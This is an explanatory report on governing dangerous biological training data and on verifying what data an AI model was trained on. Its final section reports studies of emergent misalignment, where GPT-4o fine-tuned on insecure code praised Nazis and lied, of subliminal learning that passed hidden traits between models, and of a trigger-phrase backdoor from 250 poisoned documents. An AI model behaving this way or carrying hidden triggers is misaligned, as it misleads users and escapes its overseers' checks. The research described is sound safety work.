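Biologists increasingly use AI models that learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. These models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or propose new proteins. The worry is that a model trained on detailed data about dangerous viruses could help someone design a worse one. Some developers already leave virus data out for this reason. But Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have to guess which data is risky because they have no expert guidance.

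Pannu is one of the researchers behind the main proposal for controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with tighter access at each level. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Science*, argues for such controls. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of early genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the principle of controlling such data. The levels are one group's attempt to put that principle into practice.

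### The five levels

The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, and each adds to the controls of the one below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
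| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | An authority approves each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural forms | Users pass screening in advance |

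BDL-1 mostly contains sequences and structures. The higher levels focus on functional data, which records what a virus does, such as how well a variant spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data higher because living bodies are so complex that a model probably can't predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if this worked broadly.

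At BDL-1, the data provider would record each access and look for odd behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 adds hardware keys and hidden watermarks for tracing leaks. Higher levels add decoys, false records that reveal an intruder who opens them. Some of these tools are not ready. Watermarks don't reliably survive editing, and even according to the proposal, it may be impossible to hide data durably from the researchers who work with it. Logs, identity checks and download limits are ordinary technology and could be introduced much sooner.

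The framework applies only to newly created data. It would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

### Training inside a secure research environment

Normally a researcher downloads a dataset to train a model on it, and the provider loses control of the data. BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would instead stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where researchers submit their code. The operator approves the researcher, the institution and the project. The code then runs on isolated machines, and the operator checks the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse English health records this way, and permits for health data often rely on similar systems.

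The final check is much harder when the result is a trained model. A table of averages reveals little about any single record, but a model may have memorised some of its training data, and it also has the ability the controls are meant to contain. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from taking out the weights (the learned parameters) of models trained on the most hazardous material. Other models would have to pass safety tests before researchers could take them out. The health platforms show that the approach works for analysis, but not that it works for large training runs, which may need specially built computing clusters. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a platform that small laboratories could use for a fee.

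Academics may also have little reason to cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, notes that universities took years to start rewarding researchers for publishing open software. Most promotion committees would not give the same credit for a model behind access controls. The post discusses a parallel scheme from NTI, a security non-profit, that would control access to finished biological AI tools. The problem is at least as serious for researchers whose models can never leave the building.

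### Who would classify data and admit users

Under the proposal, the scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would also cover private laboratories, unlike many American biosafety rules, which bind only institutions that take federal grants.

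The proposal is less clear about who would license the users. Operators of secure environments would approve researchers and institutions, but the proposal does not specify whether the board would have to agree. This could matter a lot in practice, because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want a fast, guaranteed response but don't suggest a number of days.

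No government appears to have adopted the levels. In the Lawfare podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed enforcing them through conditions on NIH grants or through a mandatory federal system. Grant conditions would probably be quicker to introduce, but they would not cover laboratories that take no public money. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats biological data governance as one part of preventing attacks, alongside rules for AI tools and the screening of DNA orders. An appendix covers legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI.

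Some current American proposals aim to make biological data easier to use. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would give researchers a single point of entry to high-quality data, especially data the federal government funds or manages. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, calls federal biological data "ungoverned" and wants one tiered framework to replace the agencies' incompatible agreements. A single point of entry would be a convenient place to check users, although neither plan is the BDL system.

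### Whether withholding data withholds ability

The case for access controls assumes that a model can't easily acquire a dangerous ability without the relevant data. Early evidence comes from two biological models. Removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a protein model, noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from the DNA model's training data, and the model did poorly at predicting which changes help human viruses survive and reproduce.

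Leaving viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data was not a secure safeguard once the model was public. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of them fine-tuned it on such viruses. It became better at predicting other, unseen human viruses and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. These experiments did not compare the model with an identical one trained on all the data, so they don't show how much of the lost ability came back. Scale AI and its research partners found that filtered biological models may still contain some harmful knowledge, which common techniques can recover.

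The best-known experiment on chatbots, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, a commentary on open models, the filtered models performed near random chance on tests of knowledge of this material. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which took part in the research, says filtering can resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

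Casper, one of the researchers, overstated the result in a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. A later study priced this at about $50 of computing time, assuming that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

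Anthropic's 2025 study, *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, found a smaller effect. Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model was not much better than chance, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect stronger models.

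### The protein experiment of October 2026

UK AISI and its partners have since run the most useful test for biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data, to compare models of the same design and size. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

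In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers scored each ranking against laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. For the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score on 31 sets of viral results by 0.124. Scores on 186 non-viral sets hardly changed.

Filtering also mattered more as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. The filtered models got about 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement on viral proteins and 99% of their improvement on other proteins. This suggests that building a larger model does not make up for the missing data, which is encouraging for data controls.

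The averages hide large differences between viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation scores had fallen. Some other families showed almost no loss. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviruses, so there may have been less ability for filtering to remove in other families. A regulator could not assume that withholding data on a given virus would make a model much worse at handling it.

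Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored most of the lost performance. For the largest model, full recovery on the hardest measure took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. At the same rates, recovery cost about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and about $1 for the one with 150 million. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

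The compute needed to undo the filter is still tiny, though it is rising and could eventually become an obstacle. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, and undoing the filter took less than half a percent of that. The study used only one model design and trained each version once, so the exact figures could differ for other designs or training runs. Its tests also measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

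### Why cheap recovery may favour controlling the data

If a developer releases a filtered model and the missing data is on a public website, anyone with basic skills can combine the two for less than $80. Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for a model with public weights. But every full recovery in the protein experiment used the missing data. Someone who couldn't get that data would have found recovery much harder, even with unlimited computing power.

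Controlling computing power would do little here. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, pretraining the largest model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000. It would take less than a thousandth of the computing power set as the EU's threshold for advanced models. Producing new functional data takes laboratories, specialists and often years of work, so the data is scarcer than the computing power.

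Keeping a finished model private may also become less effective. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools whose developers published only partial details. If agents get good at this, keeping a model's design secret will offer little protection, but an agent would still need data to train the copy.

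Narrow controls also look fairly efficient. In the 650-million-parameter model, a filter that removed 0.11% of entries had nearly two thirds as much effect on viral proteins as the strictest filter, which removed 42 times as many. The effects stayed mostly within the removed virus families, so restricting one family need not damage research on others. For the same reason, a regulator would have to anticipate which families are dangerous.

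The experiment doesn't directly test the BDL proposal, however. Maiwald and colleagues withheld existing sequences, which are mostly public and would stay public under the proposal. Its strictest levels protect new functional data, and nobody has yet shown how much worse a model gets without that data. The obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with functional data, presumably inside a secure environment.

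### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States already has a law controlling access to sensitive data, although its purpose is to keep personal data away from rival states. The Justice Department's rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025, and its main auditing duties followed on 6 October 2025. It restricts deals that would give certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to large amounts of Americans' data. It also covers companies and people with specified ties to those countries.

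The rule applies once the data involved in such deals over 12 months exceeds a threshold:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data on people, such as their proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or personal finances | More than 10,000 people |
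| Listed personal identifiers, in certain combinations | More than 100,000 people |

The rule applies even to data that has been encrypted or stripped of names. American companies may not sell data above these thresholds to the listed countries or give them access to bulk genetic data through other kinds of deal. Some contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are lawful if the company follows set security requirements. The Justice Department can license deals that the rule would otherwise forbid.

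This rule applies to the dataset itself, since a sale can break it whether or not the buyer ever trains a model. It also covers some uses of trained algorithms. In one of its examples, licensing an algorithm counts as evasion because the purpose is to let a parent company in a listed country extract personal data from what the algorithm learned.

The thresholds are much easier to apply than the BDL categories, because a company only has to count people or devices. Bloomfield and colleagues want to make their own rules similarly objective by specifying virus families, data types and quantities. But counting works less well for pathogens, because a small dataset on a dangerous virus could pose more risk than a huge one on harmless viruses. The American rule would not solve this problem, because its definition of human biological data excludes pathogen data contained in human datasets.

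### Public data and models that generalise

The most obvious objection to the BDL proposal is that much of the relevant data is already public. As Axios points out, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web, but that is also a reason to act before more appears. This argument for acting early is persuasive only if future data will be much more useful than what people can already download. That may well be true of functional data, which is expensive to produce and still limited. The argument is less convincing for ordinary viral sequences, since a few more would add little to the large public collections.

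A related objection is that models could learn the restricted skills from unrestricted data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will still need large datasets, which supports the controls. But the protein experiment also provides evidence for the objection. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap.

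The unfiltered model also improved with the same extra training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Withholding data therefore kept the filtered model behind, but it did not cap that model's ability at a safe level. If permitted data keeps improving, a filtered model could eventually pass the level a regulator considers dangerous.

General-purpose models are also learning more biology. In February 2026 Pannu told Axios that the concern was specialised models, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) has since found that Claude Fable 5.2 predicts little-studied bacterial proteins better than every open protein model in the comparison. The test doesn't show whether Claude learned from viral proteins, but a rule that covered only specialised biological models would now be too narrow. Controls on the data avoid this problem because they apply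 whatever kind of model someone wants to train.

National borders are a further weakness, since a researcher abroad could publish data that an American laboratory must protect. Rozenshtein and colleagues say that most data in the highest levels comes from the United States, so an American law could accomplish a lot on its own at first. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that every country with major biological laboratories would eventually need to adopt similar rules for the system to work.

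### The cost in an outbreak

Restricting virus data could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, examines a scenario in which the BDL system was in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

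Much of this was functional data that would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The outbreak exemption would have allowed open sharing, but only after an expert panel decided to apply it. In January nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not yet have met. The author admires the proposal but thinks even a modest delay could have held back vaccines, tests and forecasts.

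Under the levels, an established vaccine company could have had approval in advance and worked in a secure environment from the first day. The delay would mainly have affected laboratories that had never needed access before, and many of these join the research when a new disease appears. To help such laboratories, the law could, for example, automatically suspend restrictions as soon as a public health agency reported that a new virus was spreading between people. The board could decide later whether to restore them for new data.

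Data released under any such trigger would stay public after the emergency. The exemption would therefore release the most detailed information about the viruses known to be able to cause a pandemic. Releasing it is probably still the better choice during an outbreak, when delay harms people already at risk and the danger from misuse is more remote. But the controls would then work best for viruses that have not yet caused an outbreak.

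## Proving which data a model was trained on

A company could have one dataset certified and then train its model on another. To rule this out, an inspector needs evidence that the company trained the model on the certified dataset (the inclusion claim) and on nothing else (the exclusivity claim).

Proving that a model was trained only on a particular dataset is harder than proving that the dataset was included. An inspector can prove inclusion by finding traces of that dataset, but proving exclusivity requires ruling out every other dataset, including ones the inspector has never heard of. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public data trust, gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. The developer could truthfully claim to have used the trust's data, but a certificate for that data would still mislead people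 about the model.

### Fixing a dataset with a Merkle tree

Before anyone can prove that a model was trained on a dataset, the developer has to commit to an exact version of the dataset. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash under a good function such as SHA-256. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many documents into a single number, called the root.

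A toy version uses four one-word documents: "cat", "dog", "hen" and "fox". Its hash function numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 and starts with the number of the word's first letter. For each further letter, it multiplies the total by 31 and adds that letter's number. The hash is the last three digits of the final total. For "cat", the totals are 3, then 3 × 31 + 1 = 94, then 94 × 31 + 20 = 2,934, so the hash is 934. To combine two hashes, the function multiplies the left one by 31, adds the right one and keeps the last three digits.

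| Step | Original | With "hen" changed to "pen" |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of "cat" | 934 | 934 |
| Hash of "dog" | 316 | 316 |
| Hash of "hen" or "pen" | 857 | 545 |
| Hash of "fox" | 255 | 255 |
| "cat" and "dog" combined | 270 | 270 |
| The other two combined | 822 | 150 |
| Root | 192 | 520 |

If the developer publishes the root 192 before training and later shows an inspector the altered set, the inspector will compute 520 and know that something has changed. A cheat could easily find another document that hashes to 857, because these example hashes have only three digits. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, which makes such a search hopeless.

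The developer can also prove that one document is in the tree without revealing the others. For "dog", it discloses the word and the numbers 934 and 822, and the inspector works out 316, then 270, then 192. Even for a collection the size of Olmo 3's, with roughly 5.9 billion documents, the proof would need only about 33 hashes, or one kilobyte.

A published root proves that the developer had settled on an exact collection of documents by the publication date. It does not prove that the documents are lawful or accurate, that the developer trained on them, or that it has no other data. A developer could publish the root of a decoy dataset. Hashes are also poor at finding edited copies, because adding one space to a document completely changes its hash.

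### Replaying the training record

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of proving what data produced a model. In this scheme, the developer gives the inspector the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two never match exactly because rounding differs slightly between runs, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance.

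Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer says the model trained on certain documents between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the fifth should predict them noticeably better than the fourth. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any segments of the run that the inspector repeats.

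A dishonest developer might also invent a dataset to fit the finished model. To prevent this, the scheme derives the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document changes the entire order, and the checkpoints no longer fit the dataset.

The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on about 8.8 billion tokens and also tested public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They could detect records that spliced two training runs together, contained made-up checkpoints, or listed data the developer had skipped. These tests are good evidence that the method can confirm listed data was used in training, at least for small models.

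The scheme is much weaker at proving that a developer used no other data, because an inspector cannot test whether a model remembers documents that nobody disclosed. Repeating a segment of the training can expose additions, but only if the inspector chooses the right segment. In one experiment, the researchers could detect 5% of extra computer code in one of 18 segments. Large additions cause a suspicious jump in the parameters, but a modest amount of data in a few segments can escape notice. If a developer hid such data in one of 1,000 segments and the inspector repeated ten at random, the chance of finding it would be 1%. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance.

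Later work tries to remove the rounding differences so that the inspector can demand an exact match, which would expose even small additions. In a June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the overhead of exact repeatability at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. That makes replay more practical on larger models, but the developer must still hand over its data, code and weights, and the inspector needs similar hardware.

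### Hardware that vouches for a training run

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. It can produce an attestation, a signed report of what it is running. On NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips, this report covers the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The report therefore does not identify the training data unless that software also measures the data.

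Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built software to prove which data a model was trained on. It hashes each record as it is read during training and adds the hash to a running total. The total doesn't depend on the order in which records are read, which matters because developers shuffle their data. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker cannot secretly substitute one record for another. The final report links the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished model.

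Compared with replaying a few segments, this is better evidence that the model was trained only on the disclosed data. A report that covers the whole run, from random starting parameters to the finished model, rules out undisclosed data. For fine-tuning, the report includes a hash of the starting model, so the inspector needs a report on that model's training too. The inspector must also trust Intel and NVIDIA, whose chips sign the reports.

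The researchers fully trained a model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion, using one graphics processor (GPU). They report less than 11% extra time for common operations, but they compared their system with a machine already running in protected mode, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the protection itself. Some data operations were much slower. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the data stayed on disk, though the extra time was negligible when the data fitted in protected memory.

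Protection slows training considerably when several GPUs work together, because they have to encrypt everything they send each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang et al., 2025) reports an average slowdown of 8.68 times on four GPUs. Training GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, was 41.6 times slower. Sending the data in larger batches reduced the slowdown to about three times, which would still be prohibitive for a frontier developer. Older servers can protect only their main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training there as often impractical. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU and having the protected processor repeat a random selection of them.

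The most serious problem for a regulator is physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping a GPU. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer renting machines from a reputable cloud company, but a developer trying to deceive a regulator may own the data centre. Inspectors would probably need seals, cameras or a facility run by someone else.

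### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could commit to a hidden dataset and hidden weights, then prove that training on the dataset produced the weights. The inspector would not need to see the data or trust a chip maker. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, which also lets auditors request further calculations once the developer has supplied the proof. These could include a check for a particular file.

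If such a proof covers every step from the starting parameters onwards, it supports both claims about that run. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof. *zkDL* (2023) proved each update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that a third party could repeat a comparable step in about six seconds, but would have to see the data.

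*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration on language models. It proved a step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. One step on one example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds to prepare the commitments. An inspector could check the proof in under four seconds. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 examples, taken one at a time, would require about 93 days on a single GPU. That might be acceptable for a small medical dataset, but not for pretraining.

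Some cheaper systems prove less than their names suggest:

- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their method a proof of training, with proving times of 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. But it proves how well a model scores on texts the auditor picks, which is a model-level evaluation and gives no direct evidence of what the developer trained on.
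- Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, tie a model's answers to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. They describe a statistical guarantee that the model must have been exposed to that dataset. This supports inclusion, but exposure to one dataset does not rule out another.

Even a complete proof may not settle whose data the developer used. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The company could truthfully prove that it trained on the dataset it committed to, even if that dataset contained the bank's records. Sharma's protocol therefore also checks each training record against a list the bank committed to earlier, without showing the auditor any records. In tests, it found every copied record and made no false matches. But it works only for simple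 statistical models, and nothing yet forces the company to use the same data for the training proof and the record check. The company could also evade the check by slightly altering each record, because the check finds only exact matches.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs of frontier pretraining could be ready in about three years. The developer would publish Merkle roots of the dataset and starting weights before training, then publish roots of the intermediate results at each step. An auditor's device would record traffic between machines. The auditor would choose steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that sampled calculations in those steps matched the roots. The developer could also prove that no more than a set share of its committed data triggers a public classifier, which would allow a test like China's without revealing the data.

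They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many leading open models. Like replay, checking random steps can also miss tampering if a developer alters very few of them.

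### Testing the finished model

Sometimes the developer refuses to cooperate, and only the model is available. Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record, usually by checking whether it predicts that record unusually well. Dataset inference combines this evidence across many records, since a signal that is weak in one record may be clear across a large group.

These tests have worked poorly on large language models, which are often trained on each document only once or a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024, cited by Hausenloy and colleagues) tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat random guessing. Outsiders cannot properly measure the tests' error rate on leading commercial models because they don't know which documents the developers used.

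An inspector who can see a model's internal parameters has more evidence to use. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă et al., 2026) looks for accidental associations that a model learns from a dataset. For example, in one collection of comments labelled by emotion, the word "exam" might nearly always appear with the label "fear". The method trains a reference model on the suspect dataset, measures how strongly the reference model and the inspected model each link thousands of keywords with each label, and compares the two patterns.

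Gobeajă and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a test gives a higher score to a true case than to a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Their method reached 0.980 on emotion datasets, but it did slightly worse than the best existing test on essays and posts by non-native English speakers. The emotion result comes from at most 40 true and 40 false comparisons, many of them overlapping, so it cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for a court. The model they tested had only 14 million parameters and sorted text into categories, so the method may not work on a large chatbot. They also warn that training on a similar dataset can produce a high score even if the developer never used the suspect one.

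Canaries, which are also part of Hausenloy and colleagues' policy proposal, offer firmer evidence. Suppose a publisher picks one of a million random strings, hides it on its website as a canary and keeps the choice secret. A model that was not trained on the string would have a one-in-a-million chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. But the publisher must plant the canary before the developer collects the page, and the developer's cleaning software may remove it. A model may also fail to memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. Even a clear result shows only that the string reached the training data, perhaps through someone else's copy of the page.

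Sharma cites a proof that the false-alarm rate of an ordinary membership test cannot be bounded without a comparison model trained without the disputed record. Outsiders usually cannot produce such a model. Even a test with known error rates can accuse more innocent developers than guilty ones. If 10 of 1,000 developers used a stolen dataset, a test that catches 90% of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the others would accuse nine guilty developers and about 50 innocent ones.

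Courts and regulators should therefore treat a positive result as statistical evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. That result could be a good reason to demand the developer's records. A negative result is weaker evidence still, since these tests often miss data that a model did train on. None of the tests can show that a model trained only on a given set of data, because an inspector can test only for data that someone already suspects was used.

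### What an inspector could learn from ordinary records

An inspector with legal access to a company's logs, purchase records and storage could often establish what was in the training data without any of these tools. Invoices and delivery records show what the company bought, crawler logs show which pages it downloaded, and its storage shows what it still holds. None of this proves that the company trained a model on the data, but a log showing that the training program read a particular file comes close. Staff can explain gaps in the records, and their messages may show what they intended to use.

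A developer can alter its logs, so the inspector should compare them with records that others keep. A data vendor has a copy of the contract, and a cloud company has records of how much storage and computing power it billed. The logs should also list the same folders that the data-loading code read.

The inspector could also check whether the declared data accounts for the computing power used. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If billing records implied 1.5 × 10^24, the developer would have to explain the difference. The cause might be innocent, such as failed runs or inefficient hardware, or the developer might have left out a dataset.

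This check would miss a small fine-tuning set. Another 10 million tokens would increase the total by less than 0.0002%, far less than the normal error in the records. A developer could keep those tokens on a portable drive, train on a server rented under another name, and copy back only the finished weights. An inspector might still find the payment for the server, or notice that the released model's weights differ from the last checkpoint in the logs. An inspector who found neither could report only that the search had found no other data.

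## What data checks and model tests each detect

Even an inspector who knows exactly which data went into a model cannot tell from that data alone how the model will behave. Model tests show how the model behaved in the situations tested, but not what data it was trained on. Data checks and model tests can therefore give conflicting results, and a regulator then has to decide which to act on.

| Data check | Model test | Real example | Reasonable response |
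|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Training on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious advice on other subjects | Remove the data and retrain |
| Passes | Passes | Similar code, which users had requested for teaching, caused no misbehaviour in the first tests | Approve the model, but keep the data for later tests |
| Passes | Fails | Lists of numbers passed one model's preference for cats on to another | Block the release if the trait is harmful, and find out what produced the data |
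| Fails | Passes | 250 planted documents made models write gibberish, but only after a trigger phrase | Remove the data and base new tests on it |

### Both fail

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without giving any warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

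A security scanner could have found flaws in the training code, but an inspector who saw them would probably have predicted a model that writes bad code, not one that praises Nazis. Testing the model showed how serious the problem was, and inspecting the data showed what to remove.

A regulator could reasonably require the developer to retrain the model without the bad data, starting from a copy saved before that data was used. Further training on good examples is cheaper but less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models could then pass a test made up of the standard questions, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

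Stopping training early might also help. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved a copy of each model every five steps while fine-tuning it on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy that still behaved well had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. But seven runs is a small sample, and a copy that behaved well on the study's questions might still misbehave on prompts closer to the training data.

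### Both pass

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. A reviewer could reasonably approve these examples, because a teacher may well want flawed code to show a class. The model also passed the original tests, which found no emergent misalignment. But when Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and stated in their test questions that the task was educational, they found significant misalignment.

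A regulator cannot refuse every model that might fail a test nobody has invented yet. It could approve a model like this one, tie the approval to a named version of the data and the model, and require the developer to keep the data so that evaluators can examine it again. The later test worked because it used wording from the training data, which an evaluator who had never seen that data would have had little reason to try.

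### Only the data passes

Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
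3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model may now choose cats far more often than before, although its training data never mentioned an animal. Someone could read every number in the dataset and find nothing wrong.

A regulator shouldn't assume that text from an unrelated model is safe. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to produce subliminal learning when the teacher and student had different base models, but that a later study succeeded by using ordinary language instead of numbers.

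Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also varied with the number of parameters LoRA fine-tuning added, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

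This makes subliminal learning look less dangerous for developers who do full fine-tuning. But Nief and colleagues could run these comparisons only on open models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the problem isn't confined to lists of numbers:

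- For *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Two of five animal preferences passed on strongly despite strict filtering, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning.
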